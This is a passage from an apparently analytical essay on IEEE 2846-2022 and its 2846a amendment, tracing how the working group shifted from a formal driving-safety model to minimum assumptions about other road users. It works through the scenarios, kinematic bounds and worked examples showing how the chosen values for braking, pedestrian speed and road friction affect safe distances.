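| Late 2020 | A minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions for each scenario | Common attributes of "suitable" models | Methods that can demonstrate conformance |
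| January 2022 | A minimum set of assumptions about others' reasonably foreseeable behaviour | Attributes common to "contributed" models, as informative text | Methods to "help verify" that a model considers the assumptions, as informative text |

The first change was the largest. Between the kickoff meeting and the middle of 2020, the assumptions replaced the model as the subject of the standard. The later changes look like editing but also matter. Calling a model "suitable" implies that other models are unsuitable, while "contributed" means only that somebody submitted it. A company could find that its own model lacked half the attributes on the 2022 list and still not know whether it conformed.

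The draft's approach to verification became less strict in the same way. In 2019, Intel promised tools to assess a vehicle. The 2022 methods, which range from formal proof and simulation to driving on public roads, help an engineer verify whether a model considers the listed assumptions. According to the slides, the methods define no specific pass or fail criteria for a scenario.

The 2022 scope replaced the example model with examples of how developers could use the assumptions. On 24 February 2023, IEEE SA (2023) published a separate white paper that works through how several models use the assumptions, so no single model serves as the standard's own example.

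A smaller change concerns the word "reasonable". An unapproved draft, listed by the reseller mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE P2846* (2022), defines "a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios". In the January 2022 wording, "reasonably foreseeable" describes the behaviour of other road users, and the assumptions are no longer called reasonable. The earlier phrase would have invited critics to ask whether 6 m/s² was a reasonable assumption. The later wording is less open to that challenge because it identifies a kind of behaviour without implying that any limit a company puts on it is reasonable.

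The informative text still shows the influence of RSS. The January 2022 slides list fourteen example attributes of safety models. These include defining a hazardous situation, defining proper responses and supporting regional differences in behaviour, all of which Mobileye had claimed for RSS since its early years. Another attribute, distinguishing the road user who initiates a danger from the one who responds, fits Mobileye's interest in blame. But the list also includes support for ranking safety objectives, which seems closer to Rulebooks. Overall, the list appears to combine ideas from different contributors.

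### Votes, ballot and approval

Only organizations could vote in the working group, though Weast had said it was open to "anyone with an interest" in writing the standard. The group drew up its procedures under IEEE's "entity method". IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures* for another entity-method group requires each member to be an organization with an advanced class of IEEE SA membership, and lets a representative vote on behalf of only one member. This would explain why Bosch had to upgrade its membership before it could join.

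If all of the more than 25 organizations in the group had voting rights, with one vote each, Intel held at most 4% of the votes. It could set agendas and host meetings, but to get the group to adopt RSS, it had to persuade companies that had their own models or at least did not want to adopt a competitor's.

The work also took longer than planned. The group first aimed to produce a version within a year, but by mid-2020 it was planning to release a draft for public comment in early 2021. Members commented on a first draft and settled their comments in a week of online meetings, and by the end of 2020 the group planned to ballot in the second quarter of 2021 and publish by the end of that year. In January 2022 the draft was still in recirculation, a ten-day round in which balloters see the latest changes and can reconsider their votes. The next step was review by RevCom, the IEEE committee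 that checks a finished draft before the board decides.

In February the board approved a modified PAR with the final title, *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE SA, 2022). The working group had already been working on assumptions for well over a year, so the change probably brought the PAR into line with the draft. The board approved the standard itself on 24 March (IEEE SA, 2022), and IEEE published it in April, 28 months after Intel's announcement. In slides for a transport conference the following January, IEEE still listed the working group under the original name, "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making" (IEEE, 2023).

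The public papers do not include the ballot comments or the vote count. The standard must have met IEEE's threshold for approval, but an outsider cannot tell how many organizations objected or whether any wanted a formal model back.

### Mobileye's part in the result

Intel and Mobileye did much to start the project. Intel announced it, offered the first model, hosted the first meeting and provided the chairman and temporary secretary. The announcement does not name the author of the proposal that IEEE approved, but Intel or Mobileye very probably wrote it or contributed heavily to it. The announcement describes a formal, technology-neutral model that governments could adjust by region, which closely matches Mobileye's account of RSS. The kickoff minutes do not mention Mobileye, and Intel presented RSS and declared the patents.

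The two companies did not obtain a standard that requires anyone to use the RSS formula, its definition of danger or its proper response. The standard also contains no test tools for measuring other companies' cars against RSS. This outcome is evidence against the simplest form of the charge that Mobileye wrote its own product into an IEEE standard. Intel proposed something close to that, but the working group produced a different document.

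RSS still influenced the standard in a subtler way. Under RSS, a vehicle can be called safe only relative to stated limits on what others will do, which Mobileye had been calling "reasonable and foreseeable". IEEE 2846 is built on the same idea and uses nearly the same words. The idea was not exclusive to Mobileye, since SFF also needed such limits, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" has a long history in law and safety engineering. But a standard organized around limits on other road users suits a company whose model already uses them better than one whose software learns to drive from examples and has no explicit limits to show.

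The only reason for the change recorded in the minutes is the technical one that nearly all formal models need assumptions, which is a good reason and may be sufficient. The patents may also have contributed, because a list of limits on speed and braking is much less likely than a complete model to require a licence. The quarrel between Mobileye and NVIDIA may have contributed too, since neither company had much to gain from the other's model becoming the reference. These last two explanations fit the sequence of events, but no public document from the group confirms either.

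Weast may have come to think that agreement on assumptions was the more useful goal, as he argued in July 2020. Or he may have accepted that goal because a standard built on RSS could not have passed, and a narrower one developed with Intel as chair was better than none. He still made large claims for the project in an interview published as IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, saying that society had to come to terms with "how safe is safe enough" and that P2846 would help it do so.

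## What IEEE 2846-2022 and its amendment require

The binding part of the standard that IEEE published on 22 April 2022 is a minimum list of limits on other road users' movements, which developers must consider in a set of common driving scenarios. The standard does not answer Weast's question of how safe is safe enough.

IEEE sells the 59-page text. The fullest free account is a set of slides that IEEE prepared in January 2022, when the draft was in a late round of voting. Most of the lists in the slides are labeled as samples. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* is based on the published version and gives the bounds for four scenarios, so readers can compare much of the draft with the final text.

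### The two main definitions

The standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* credits this phrase to ISO 26262, the older standard on vehicle electronics, so the working group seems to have borrowed it.

"Technically possible" excludes very little. Limited tyre grip prevents a car from braking to an instant stop, but the car can stop almost instantly by hitting a parked lorry. A pedestrian can jump sideways off the kerb. Whether a designer has to allow for either event therefore depends on how often it happens, and the definition sets no minimum rate. A strict reading of "measurable" covers anything researchers have recorded often enough to count, including rare emergency stops at the limit of tyre grip, while a looser reading of "credible" lets a designer leave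 out whatever seems far-fetched. A company that assumed no car brakes harder than 3 m/s² would probably fail on both readings, but it could make a case for 6, 8 or 10 m/s².

The working group had dropped the phrase "reasonable assumptions" from the scope by January 2022, but the phrase still appears on the catalogue page for the published standard (IEEE, 2022). A buyer who reads only that page might conclude that IEEE had judged particular assumptions to be reasonable.

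The definition of a safety-related model is also broad. According to the notes in IEEE's slides, the model can run in the car or in an analysis tool elsewhere, and it can represent other road users as well as the ego vehicle. A simulated driver that a company uses to test its cars could therefore count. A company can also divide the assumptions among several models, such as one for pedestrians and another for following cars.

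Under the standard, developers "shall" consider the minimum set when they develop such a model. An engineer using RSS considers the front car's maximum braking by entering a number for it in the safe-distance formula. Other cases are less clear. If engineers running shuttles on a private site, where every vehicle moves at walking pace, examine the same assumption and record why it hardly matters there, they have arguably considered it too.

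### From a scenario to a bound

The working group followed the same steps to derive bounds for each scenario. It described the road layout and the road users present, then listed the kinematic properties that govern each road user's motion. If a change in a property could bring that road user closer to the ego vehicle, the group treated the property as relevant to safety and wrote a bound for it.

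When the ego vehicle follows another car, for example, the group needed to bound how hard the car in front brakes, because braking closes the gap. It did not need to limit that car's forward acceleration, which only widens the gap. For a car in the next lane, sideways acceleration also matters because it could move that car into the ego vehicle's path.

The group applied these steps to pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, including both human-driven cars and cars with an ADS. The table lists the properties the group used, with symbols from the slides and units from *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior*, except for response time, which is given in its usual unit.

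| Symbol | Property of the other road user | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Speed | Maximum | m/s |
| $\alpha$ | Acceleration | Maximum | m/s² |
| $\beta$ | Braking | Maximum, minimum or both | m/s² |
| $h$ | Heading angle | Maximum | degrees |
| $h'$ | Rate of change of heading | Maximum | degrees per second |
| $\lambda$ | Sideways wandering within a lane | Maximum | m |
| $\rho$ | Response time | Maximum | s |

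Speed, acceleration and braking can each be longitudinal (along the road, marked *lon*) or lateral (across it, marked *lat*). Only braking has both a maximum and a minimum limit, because a car in front is dangerous if it brakes too hard and a car behind is dangerous if it doesn't brake hard enough.

The drawings in the slides also mark the distance between the two road users, which the ego vehicle measures with its sensors, but the lists set no bound on it. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* explains that a vehicle plans from two inputs, the current state of the road users around it and the bounds on what they may do next. The standard deals with the bounds.

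### The seven initial scenarios

The January 2022 slides present seven scenarios. IEEE describes them as building blocks for more complicated situations and warns against treating them as a complete list. The table compares the bounds in the slides with the additional bounds in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior*, which covers the first four scenarios.

| Scenario | Bounds in the slides | Further bounds in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* |
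|---|---|---|
| Following another road user | Maximum braking | None |
| Driving alongside | Lateral speed, lateral acceleration, response time | Minimum lateral braking, heading, wandering |
| Driving between a leader and a follower (bounds on the follower) | Maximum acceleration, minimum braking, response time | None |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Longitudinal speed, rate of change of heading, response time | Lateral speed, acceleration in both directions, maximum and minimum longitudinal braking, minimum lateral braking, wandering |
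| Oncoming traffic | Maximum acceleration, minimum braking, wandering | Not covered |
| Intersection, visible road users | Maximum and minimum braking, rate of change of heading, response time | Not covered |
| Intersection, hidden road users | Maximum braking, rate of change of heading, acceleration in both directions | Not covered |

The two sources do not conflict on any bound, although the paper leaves out response time because its traffic recordings have no data on it. The samples are incomplete for driving alongside and for people crossing, and they may be equally incomplete for the last three scenarios. Some of the drawings support this. For example, the drawing for oncoming traffic also marks speed and response time, which the sample list omits.

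**Following.** The ego vehicle drives behind another road user with nobody behind it. The list has one entry, a limit on how hard that road user brakes at any moment *t*:

$$\beta^{lon}(t) \le \beta^{lon}_{max}$$

The scenario begins while the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision without an emergency manoeuvre, so it doesn't describe a car that has just cut in at 40 m when the safe distance is 79 m.

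**Driving alongside.** Here the other road user keeps to a path that doesn't cross the ego vehicle's, though the space between them may be small and they may be travelling in opposite directions. Combining the slides with the published text gives six bounds, which match the six properties marked on IEEE's drawing:

$$v^{lat}(t) \le v^{lat}_{max}, \qquad \alpha^{lat}(t) \le \alpha^{lat}_{max}, \qquad \beta^{lat}(t) \ge \beta^{lat}_{min}$$

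$$h(t) \le h_{max}, \qquad \lambda(t) \le \lambda_{max}, \qquad \rho \le \rho_{max}$$

If a cyclist drifts towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 m/s, notices after one second and then slows the drift at 0.5 m/s², they come 0.75 m closer before the sideways movement stops. If they take two seconds to notice, they come 1.25 m closer. A designer therefore needs limits for response time and minimum lateral braking, as well as for drift speed, to decide how much room to leave when passing.

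**Between a leader and a follower.** The bound on the leader is the same as in the first scenario. The follower has three:

$$\alpha^{lon}(t) \le \alpha^{lon}_{max}, \qquad \beta^{lon}(t) \ge \beta^{lon}_{min}, \qquad \rho \le \rho_{max}$$

This list is probably complete, although the slides call it a sample too. IEEE's drawing marks only these three properties on the follower, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* gives the first two as the minimum set, not counting response time.

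The follower's minimum braking matters because a car that brakes hard to avoid the vehicle in front may be hit from behind. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m apart, when the ego vehicle starts to brake. If the driver behind takes a second to respond, speeds up by 1 m/s during that second, and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind needs about 111 m to stop. It starts 40 m back, so the ego vehicle must take at least 71 m to stop and can brake at no more than about 6.4 m/s².

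| Assumed minimum braking of the car behind | Distance it needs to stop | Hardest the ego vehicle can brake without being hit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 111 m | 6.4 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 151 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 191 m | 3.0 m/s² |

The last row creates a problem for the ego vehicle in the earlier example, which keeps 79 m from the car ahead because it can guarantee braking of 4 m/s². If it brakes at that rate, the car behind may hit it, and if it brakes at only 3 m/s², it may hit the car ahead. It has little control over the gap behind, so to brake safely at 3 m/s² it would have to lengthen the gap ahead to about 119 m, according to the RSS formula.

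The standard doesn't require the ego vehicle to make this adjustment. A company could consider the follower's minimum braking, decide that keeping a safe gap is the following driver's job, and still let its car brake at 4 m/s².

**A pedestrian or cyclist crossing.** This scenario has the longest list because a person can approach the ego vehicle's path by moving along the road as well as across it. The list includes both limits on braking, since a pedestrian who stops suddenly halfway across stays in the car's way, while one who slows too little may reach its path sooner than expected. The standard's version is set at or near a crosswalk and includes people who cross against the signal. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* adapted it to recordings of people crossing where there is no crosswalk, so the paper's list may not match the standard's exactly.

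**Oncoming traffic.** The ego vehicle's path may briefly overlap with that of an oncoming road user, for example during legal overtaking. If both vehicles travel at 25 m/s and overtaking takes eight seconds, they cover 400 m between them. If the oncoming car accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout, it covers another 64 m. A model that left out this acceleration could classify overtaking as safe when there isn't enough room.

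**Intersections.** Traffic law determines who has right of way, but according to IEEE's slides, other road users may violate it or give it up. The sample bounds again include both a maximum and a minimum for braking. A crossing car that stops suddenly may block the junction, and one that brakes gently may roll further into it than expected.

At a junction, drivers rely heavily on assumptions about whether other people will obey the rules, which kinematic bounds leave out. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian near a marked crossing. A designer might reasonably assume that an adult who is not on the marked area will wait for the car to pass, whereas a child might walk out believing that they have priority. The two could have the same maximum speed and response time, and a list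 of speeds and braking rates does not include the assumption about whether each will start to cross.

When a bus, a tree or a sharp bend hides part of the junction, the ego vehicle can't measure the position or speed of anyone there, so the model has to assume both that someone may be there and how fast they may be moving. IEEE's drawing marks speed for this scenario, but the sample list leaves it out.

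### Limits without numbers

Every bound in the slides is an inequality with a symbol rather than a number on the right-hand side. Papers that use the published standard confirm that IEEE did not add numbers before publishing it. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior* defines each maximum as "the reasonably foreseeable maximum assumed value" and takes its own numbers from drone recordings of traffic on a German university campus. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to extract such values from real data. Salem and colleagues note that the standard mentions the need for regulators or manufacturers to refine its assumptions.

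IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, advises developers on finding values. This indirectly confirms that the standard does not supply them, since developers would hardly need the advice if it did.

A single symbol can also take several values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior*, for example, gives each class of road user its own value for maximum braking. According to the slides, the scenarios can accommodate different operational design domains, meaning the conditions in which a company designs its system to drive. A company could therefore use one limit for dry motorways and another for icy streets. Salem and colleagues object that the standard does not specify how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions a developer needs. A car that never leaves the motorway may need few assumptions about pedestrians,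 but the standard gives the car's designers no rule for deciding which ones they can drop.

### The informative parts

On its home page, IEEE describes the minimum set as normative and the rest of the standard as informative. The informative part consists of a list of model attributes, verification methods and several annexes.

Engineers can check ten of the fourteen example attributes by inspecting the model, including whether it incorporates the laws of physics and whether it supports emergency manoeuvres. The other four, such as whether the model allows for people who break traffic rules, need testing or evidence from traffic. IEEE includes "accommodates acceptable risk" among the ten, but inspection can only confirm that a model has a parameter for risk tolerance, such as the maximum braking of the car in front in RSS. It can't show whether the value chosen for that parameter makes the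 risk acceptable.

The slides also work through one verification method in detail. In it, the car has a planner that proposes a path and a separate monitor that evaluates it, similar to the checking layer in RSS. Engineers use the monitor to confirm that the planned path takes the model's assumptions into account.

In the car-following example, this check would show whether the software contains and uses a limit on the lead vehicle's braking, but not whether that limit is high enough. The methods include no pass or fail criteria. In IEEE's map of related work, those criteria belong to the safety metrics that SAE and Arizona's Institute for Automated Mobility are developing.

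One annex explains how to use the assumptions to generate tests in simulation. The developer starts from one of the standard's scenarios, chooses the properties to vary, sets a range for each and then picks exact values for each test. The developer excludes physically impossible combinations. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s with its nose pointing 5° away from the lane moves sideways at about 1.3 m/s. With the same heading and speed, it could move sideways at 3 m/s only if it were skidding.

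Using the bounds this way avoids a lot of pointless simulation, but it can also exclude dangerous cases. If a developer assumes that cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² and generates tests only within that limit, the simulated ego vehicle will never encounter a car that brakes at 8 m/s², which in the earlier example could lead to a collision at 44 km/h. The developer has to test outside the bounds to find out what happens when another road user exceeds them.

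### What the standard excludes

IEEE excludes sources of uncertainty, such as perception and prediction errors, from the standard's scope. Perception is the car's detection and measurement of what is around it. Suppose the ego vehicle's sensors measure the distance to the car ahead as 79 m when it is 70 m. If that car then brakes at 8 m/s², within the assumed limit, an ego vehicle braking at 4 m/s² can still hit it at about 31 km/h. The standard does not address this crash because it results from a measurement error rather than a violated assumption.

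A prediction estimates what another road user will probably do, whereas a bound limits what that road user could do. Software may wrongly predict that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, even though the pedestrian never exceeds the assumed maximum speed. Separating these errors from the assumptions makes sense because ISO 21448 already covers hazards of that kind, but it also means a company can conform to IEEE 2846 with a car whose perception system works poorly.

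The scope also states that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that the standard prescribes neither the ego vehicle's behaviour nor a procedure for assessing conformity, and that it doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe with each other.

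For example, a conforming car whose designers assumed braking of no more than 6 m/s² may hit another company's conforming car that brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency. Neither company has to tell the other which number it chose.

A common test would not necessarily solve this problem. Li and colleagues study an arrangement in which a regulator publishes a set of reference vehicles and each company tests its own car against them. Two cars can each be safe with the same reference vehicle but unsafe with each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where two points are "safe" if they lie within a certain distance of each other. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be within that distance of it but up to twice that distance apart.

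The paper proposes a stricter test, which a car passes only if it is safe with the reference vehicles and with every group of cars that is itself safe with those vehicles. This test would require an agreed definition of an unacceptable outcome, which IEEE 2846 does not contain.

### Amendment 2846a

The working group invited proposals for further projects soon after it published the standard. By June 2022, members had suggested more complex scenarios, guidelines for selecting and validating assumptions, and work on how an ADS should respond under those assumptions, including in poor visibility. IEEE (2022) set a deadline of 25 July and required three member organizations to support each proposal. Work on responses would have brought the group closer to defining safe driving, which was part of Intel's 2019 plan.

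In January 2023, IEEE presented two new projects. The guidelines became IEEE 3321, and the additional scenarios became an amendment, P2846a, led by Qiming Zhao of Denso, a Japanese car-parts supplier. The amendment's scope rules out prescribing "any specific on-road behaviors expected of an ADS" in the new scenarios.

According to IEEE's project description, the amendment defines a minimum set of assumptions for additional scenarios and road users. Some scenarios involve changes in the road, such as merging lanes, and others involve actions by other road users, such as changing lanes. The description does not name the additional types of road user. The amendment also gives guidelines for combining simple scenarios into more complex ones and choosing assumptions for the combined scenarios.

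These additions address a gap in the first seven scenarios. A car that changes lanes in front of the ego vehicle starts alongside it, crosses its path and ends up ahead, possibly at much less than the safe distance. A developer using the original standard would have to combine the scenario for driving alongside with the one for following. But in the first the other car never crosses the ego vehicle's path, and the second begins with a gap that is already large enough. The amendment treats the lane change as a separate scenario. It is not clear from IEEE's public descriptions whether the amendment gives a separate limit for each stage of the manoeuvre.

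Like the original standard, the amendment took longer than planned. The group first expected to finish it in early 2024. That February, IEEE (2024) reported that the draft was nearly complete and the group hoped to publish it by the end of the year. The bookseller mystandards.biz lists a draft dated June 2025 and a 26-page approved version that IEEE (2026) issued on 10 March 2026. The IEEE SA Standards Board probably approved the text in 2025, since the amendment's official number is 2846a-2025.

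In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) described the amendment as recently published, but said that only the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. In July, the working group's home page still listed the amendment as "Pending publication". The latest 2026 copy of IEEE's catalogue page listed it as an "Approved Draft Standard". In late 2026, developers could buy and use the approved draft, but there was no sign that IEEE had issued the final edition.

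The group that completed the amendment was also much smaller than the one that wrote the original standard. The May report lists eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Neither Intel nor Mobileye is among them. The group planned to invite proposals for its next projects at a workshop in San Diego on 30 July 2026, and IEEE's catalogue listed no active project. IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, so the group has until 2032 to revise the original list.

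## Choosing values for the assumptions, 2022–2026

A developer who follows IEEE 2846 has to choose a number for every symbol on its lists. Six days after the standard came out, the working group offered some help in IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), which gathers what earlier standards, regulations and scientific papers report about how people and vehicles move.

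### Pedestrian speeds in the literature

The group reviewed 30 documents and summarized their values for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It noted details of each document, including the year, country, driving scenario, type of road, weather, sensors and sample size. Developers need such details because people jogging in a laboratory may not move like people hurrying across a junction. In its January 2022 slides, IEEE showed a sample of the results, all forward speeds of pedestrians.

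| Setting | Average speed | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk at an intersection without signals | 1.5 m/s | Not given |
| Crosswalk at an intersection | 1.93 m/s | Not given |
| Jaywalkers at an intersection | 1.8 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
| Walking in a laboratory (two studies) | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Jogging in a laboratory (two studies) | 2.5 m/s (average of peak speeds) | 4.0 m/s |
| Jaywalker at an intersection, running | Not given | 12.4 m/s |

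The average speeds of people crossing at intersections agree fairly well. But IEEE 2846 uses a maximum speed, and the maximum speeds in the sample differ almost sevenfold.

The figure of 12.4 m/s looks odd because it is about 45 km/h, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed when he set the 100 m world record in 2009. IEEE attributes it to three references together and marks it with an asterisk, but does not explain the asterisk in the slides. The figure is more likely the limit of human running speed than a jaywalker's measured speed. If so, it is technically possible but too rare to count as reasonably foreseeable. Without it, the highest speed in the sample is the jaywalker's 4.6 m/s.

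The review also discusses gaps in the research, such as places and types of vulnerable road user that few studies cover. The group intended to expand and update the review, but its home page lists no later edition.

### A pedestrian hidden behind a van

An example shows how much the choice of speed matters. An automated car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) past a parked van when a person comes out from behind it, 2 m from the car's path. The car needs 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s².

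If the person moves at 1.8 m/s, they reach the car's path after 1.1 s. By then the car has been braking for about 0.6 s and has slowed to 7.4 m/s, or 27 km/h. If they run at 4.6 m/s, they get there in 0.43 s, before the car begins to brake.

A cautious designer might require that the car be able to stop before the person reaches its path. The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which the car could pass the van under that rule.

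| Assumed speed of the pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Speed of the car by then | Highest speed from which the car could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 22 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s | 1.11 s | 27 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | 0.50 s | 40 km/h | None |
| 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | 40 km/h | None |
| 12.4 m/s | 0.16 s | 40 km/h | None |

Even a small increase in the assumed pedestrian speed, from 1.5 to 1.8 m/s, lowers the car's permitted speed by more than a quarter. If the pedestrian is running, no car speed is low enough, because the car takes longer to respond than the runner takes to reach its path. The designer can gain some time by having the car leave an extra metre when it passes the van. The car could then pass at 25 km/h if the assumed pedestrian speed is 1.8 m/s, but at only about 3 km/h if it is 4.6 m/s.

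Few people would accept a car that drove past every parked van at 3 km/h, or one that ignored the possibility of a running child. The designer can find a published source for either number in the literature review, but no way of deciding between them.

### What formal verification adds

In January 2022 the working group was planning another white paper, which would compare member-contributed safety models with the standard's list of common attributes. The paper it published in February 2023, *Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models*, instead explains how several formal models use reasonably foreseeable assumptions to help an automated vehicle make decisions, according to IEEE.

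IEEE's summary does not name the models. The group had surveyed three in 2020 (RSS, Safety Force Field and Rulebooks). All three would need a maximum speed for the hidden pedestrian, just as they need a limit on the front car's braking.

IEEE argues that formal models bring "transparency and certainty" because engineers can formally verify them. Anyone who knows a model and its assumed values can indeed work out what the car should do, but the certainty, as with Mobileye's proof of RSS, depends on the assumptions holding. A model that assumes a top pedestrian speed of 1.8 m/s and one that assumes 4.6 m/s can both pass formal verification, but the proof for the slower speed doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs.

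### What slopes, ice and brakes do to a fixed value

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that physics makes it harder to choose a limit for braking, even though braking looks easier to limit than human movement because physics restricts what a car can do. Intel paid for the research as part of its joint project with Edge Case Research to check and improve RSS.

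A car's tyres can brake only as hard as their grip allows. That grip equals the force pressing the car onto the road multiplied by the coefficient of friction $\mu$, which depends on both the tyre and the surface. On a downhill slope at angle $\theta$, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, so the hardest it can brake is

$$a = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Going uphill, gravity helps and the minus sign becomes a plus. The next table applies this to a 10% gradient, with typical coefficients for three surfaces.

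| Surface | 10% uphill | Level | 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road ($\mu$ = 0.8) | 8.8 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² |
| Snow ($\mu$ = 0.3) | 3.9 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Ice ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 0 |

On the icy descent the car can't slow down at all. Even on a dry road, a car climbing out of a dip can brake at 8.8 m/s², while an identical car still descending can brake at 6.8 m/s².

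Bends also limit how hard a car can brake, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. On a level dry road, a car rounding a bend of 80 m radius at 20 m/s uses 5 m/s² of its grip to stay on the curve. That leaves about 6 m/s² for braking, down from 7.8 m/s² on a straight road.

Cars also differ in how hard they can brake. Most can't exceed 1 *g* (9.81 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this holds for every vehicle on public roads. An owner may fit better brakes or stickier tyres, and even the strength of the driver's leg makes a difference. Manufacturers could cap the braking of new cars, but a strict cap would cause other crashes by lengthening emergency stopping distances. The ego vehicle's braking also varies. Its brakes may be worn, hot or wet from a puddle, and its wheels may be on ice while the car ahead brakes on a cleared strip a few centimetres to one side.

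The three researchers calculated safe distances between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, where the rear car takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at 0.3 *g* during that time. Some of their results follow.

| Braking the ego vehicle can rely on | Car ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 *g* | Car ahead brakes at 0.7–1.0 *g* | Car ahead may exceed 1 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | 664 m | 695 m | 727 m |
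| 0.3–0.4 *g* | 68 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6–1.0 *g* | 9 m | 41 m | 72 m |

Each cell gives the distance needed for the worst combination of values in its two ranges. The distances in the last column are the same as for a car ahead that stops instantly. On ice, removing the limit on how hard the car ahead can brake adds only a tenth to the gap. When the ego vehicle has good brakes and a good surface, the same change multiplies the gap by eight. The assumption that IEEE 2846 asks for therefore matters most in ordinary driving.

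A company that wanted one value to cover every condition would have to keep its cars 727 m apart, limiting a lane to about 120 cars an hour. Koopman and colleagues reject shortening that distance by choosing a less extreme "worst case" that is only probably true, because this "simply buries the problem". Their criticism also applies to anyone who takes one number from a literature review and uses it everywhere, and it is notable because one of them, Weast, later chaired the IEEE group.

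One proposal is to divide the car's operational design domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, and engineers can prove the car safe within those limits. The car then has to work out which micro-ODD it is in, using maps, weather reports and occasional brake tests. It can also switch micro-ODDs before conditions change, for example by slowing down for a bridge when the temperature is close to freezing.

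The same idea applies to the hidden pedestrian. Koopman and colleagues note that if cars treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child about to run out, the result would be permanent gridlock. They would instead have the car adjust its estimate of the danger to the circumstances. For example, it can consider a running child unlikely in the middle of the night, but it should expect a child to follow a ball that rolls into the road.

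This is better than a single fixed value, but the paper acknowledges that the car can still be wrong about which conditions apply. If it believes it is on dry road but is on ice, the proof for dry road doesn't apply. Conditions can also change halfway through a stop. In the paper's most extreme example, the ego vehicle slides down into an icy valley while the car ahead, having slid up the far side, slides back down. The paper leaves the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to later work.

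They also found a flaw in the safe-distance formula, which compares only the positions where the two cars stop. If the ego vehicle has better brakes, the formula can show it stopping behind the other car even when the two would already have collided. Their corrected version also checks the distance between the cars when they reach the same speed, which is when they are closest.

### Taking the highest value seen

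This correction matters for the first attempt to fill in the standard's bounds from traffic data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* uses almost three hours of weekday drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The footage shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users. The researchers wrote a script that treats each car in turn as the ego vehicle, finds every time it is in one of four scenarios, and stores the movements of the people and vehicles around it. The highest value in each set becomes the maximum.

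In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². If a designer assumed that the vehicle in front would never brake harder than this, the ego vehicle in the earlier examples, which can guarantee 4 m/s², would be treated as the one that can brake harder. At 50 km/h the original formula would then give a safe distance of zero, and the corrected formula would give about 1.5 m. With that 1.5 m gap, if the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit it about half a second later. If the designer had assumed 8 m/s², the gap would have been 23 m.

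Nobody on the campus made an emergency stop during those three hours. That is weak evidence about whether emergency stops are reasonably foreseeable, since a short recording is unlikely to capture a rare event. The highest value seen also tends to rise as the recording gets longer, so a company that collected less data would end up with more permissive limits.

Some of the other results would be unsafe or useless as limits:

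- For cyclists beside the ego vehicle, the maximum sideways speed is 0.0 m/s, from 73 cases. A car that relied on this would leave no room for a wobble, although the same cyclists wandered by up to 0.66 m.
- For a vehicle behind the ego vehicle, the minimum braking is 0.0001 m/s². A car braking at that rate from 50 km/h would take about 39 hours to stop. The script probably counted every slight slowing, whereas the standard's bound is meant to describe a driver who needs to brake.
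- For pedestrians crossing the road, the maximum speed is 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h. Few people can run that fast, so it may be a tracking error, but the researchers do not comment on it.

They warn that their limit for pedestrians walking ahead of a car rests on only three cases and may not be representative. The standard's procedure worked for identifying which movements to measure, but it did not include a method for deriving a limit from the measurements, and the highest value in a small sample is a poor choice of limit.

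### Deciding how rare is rare enough

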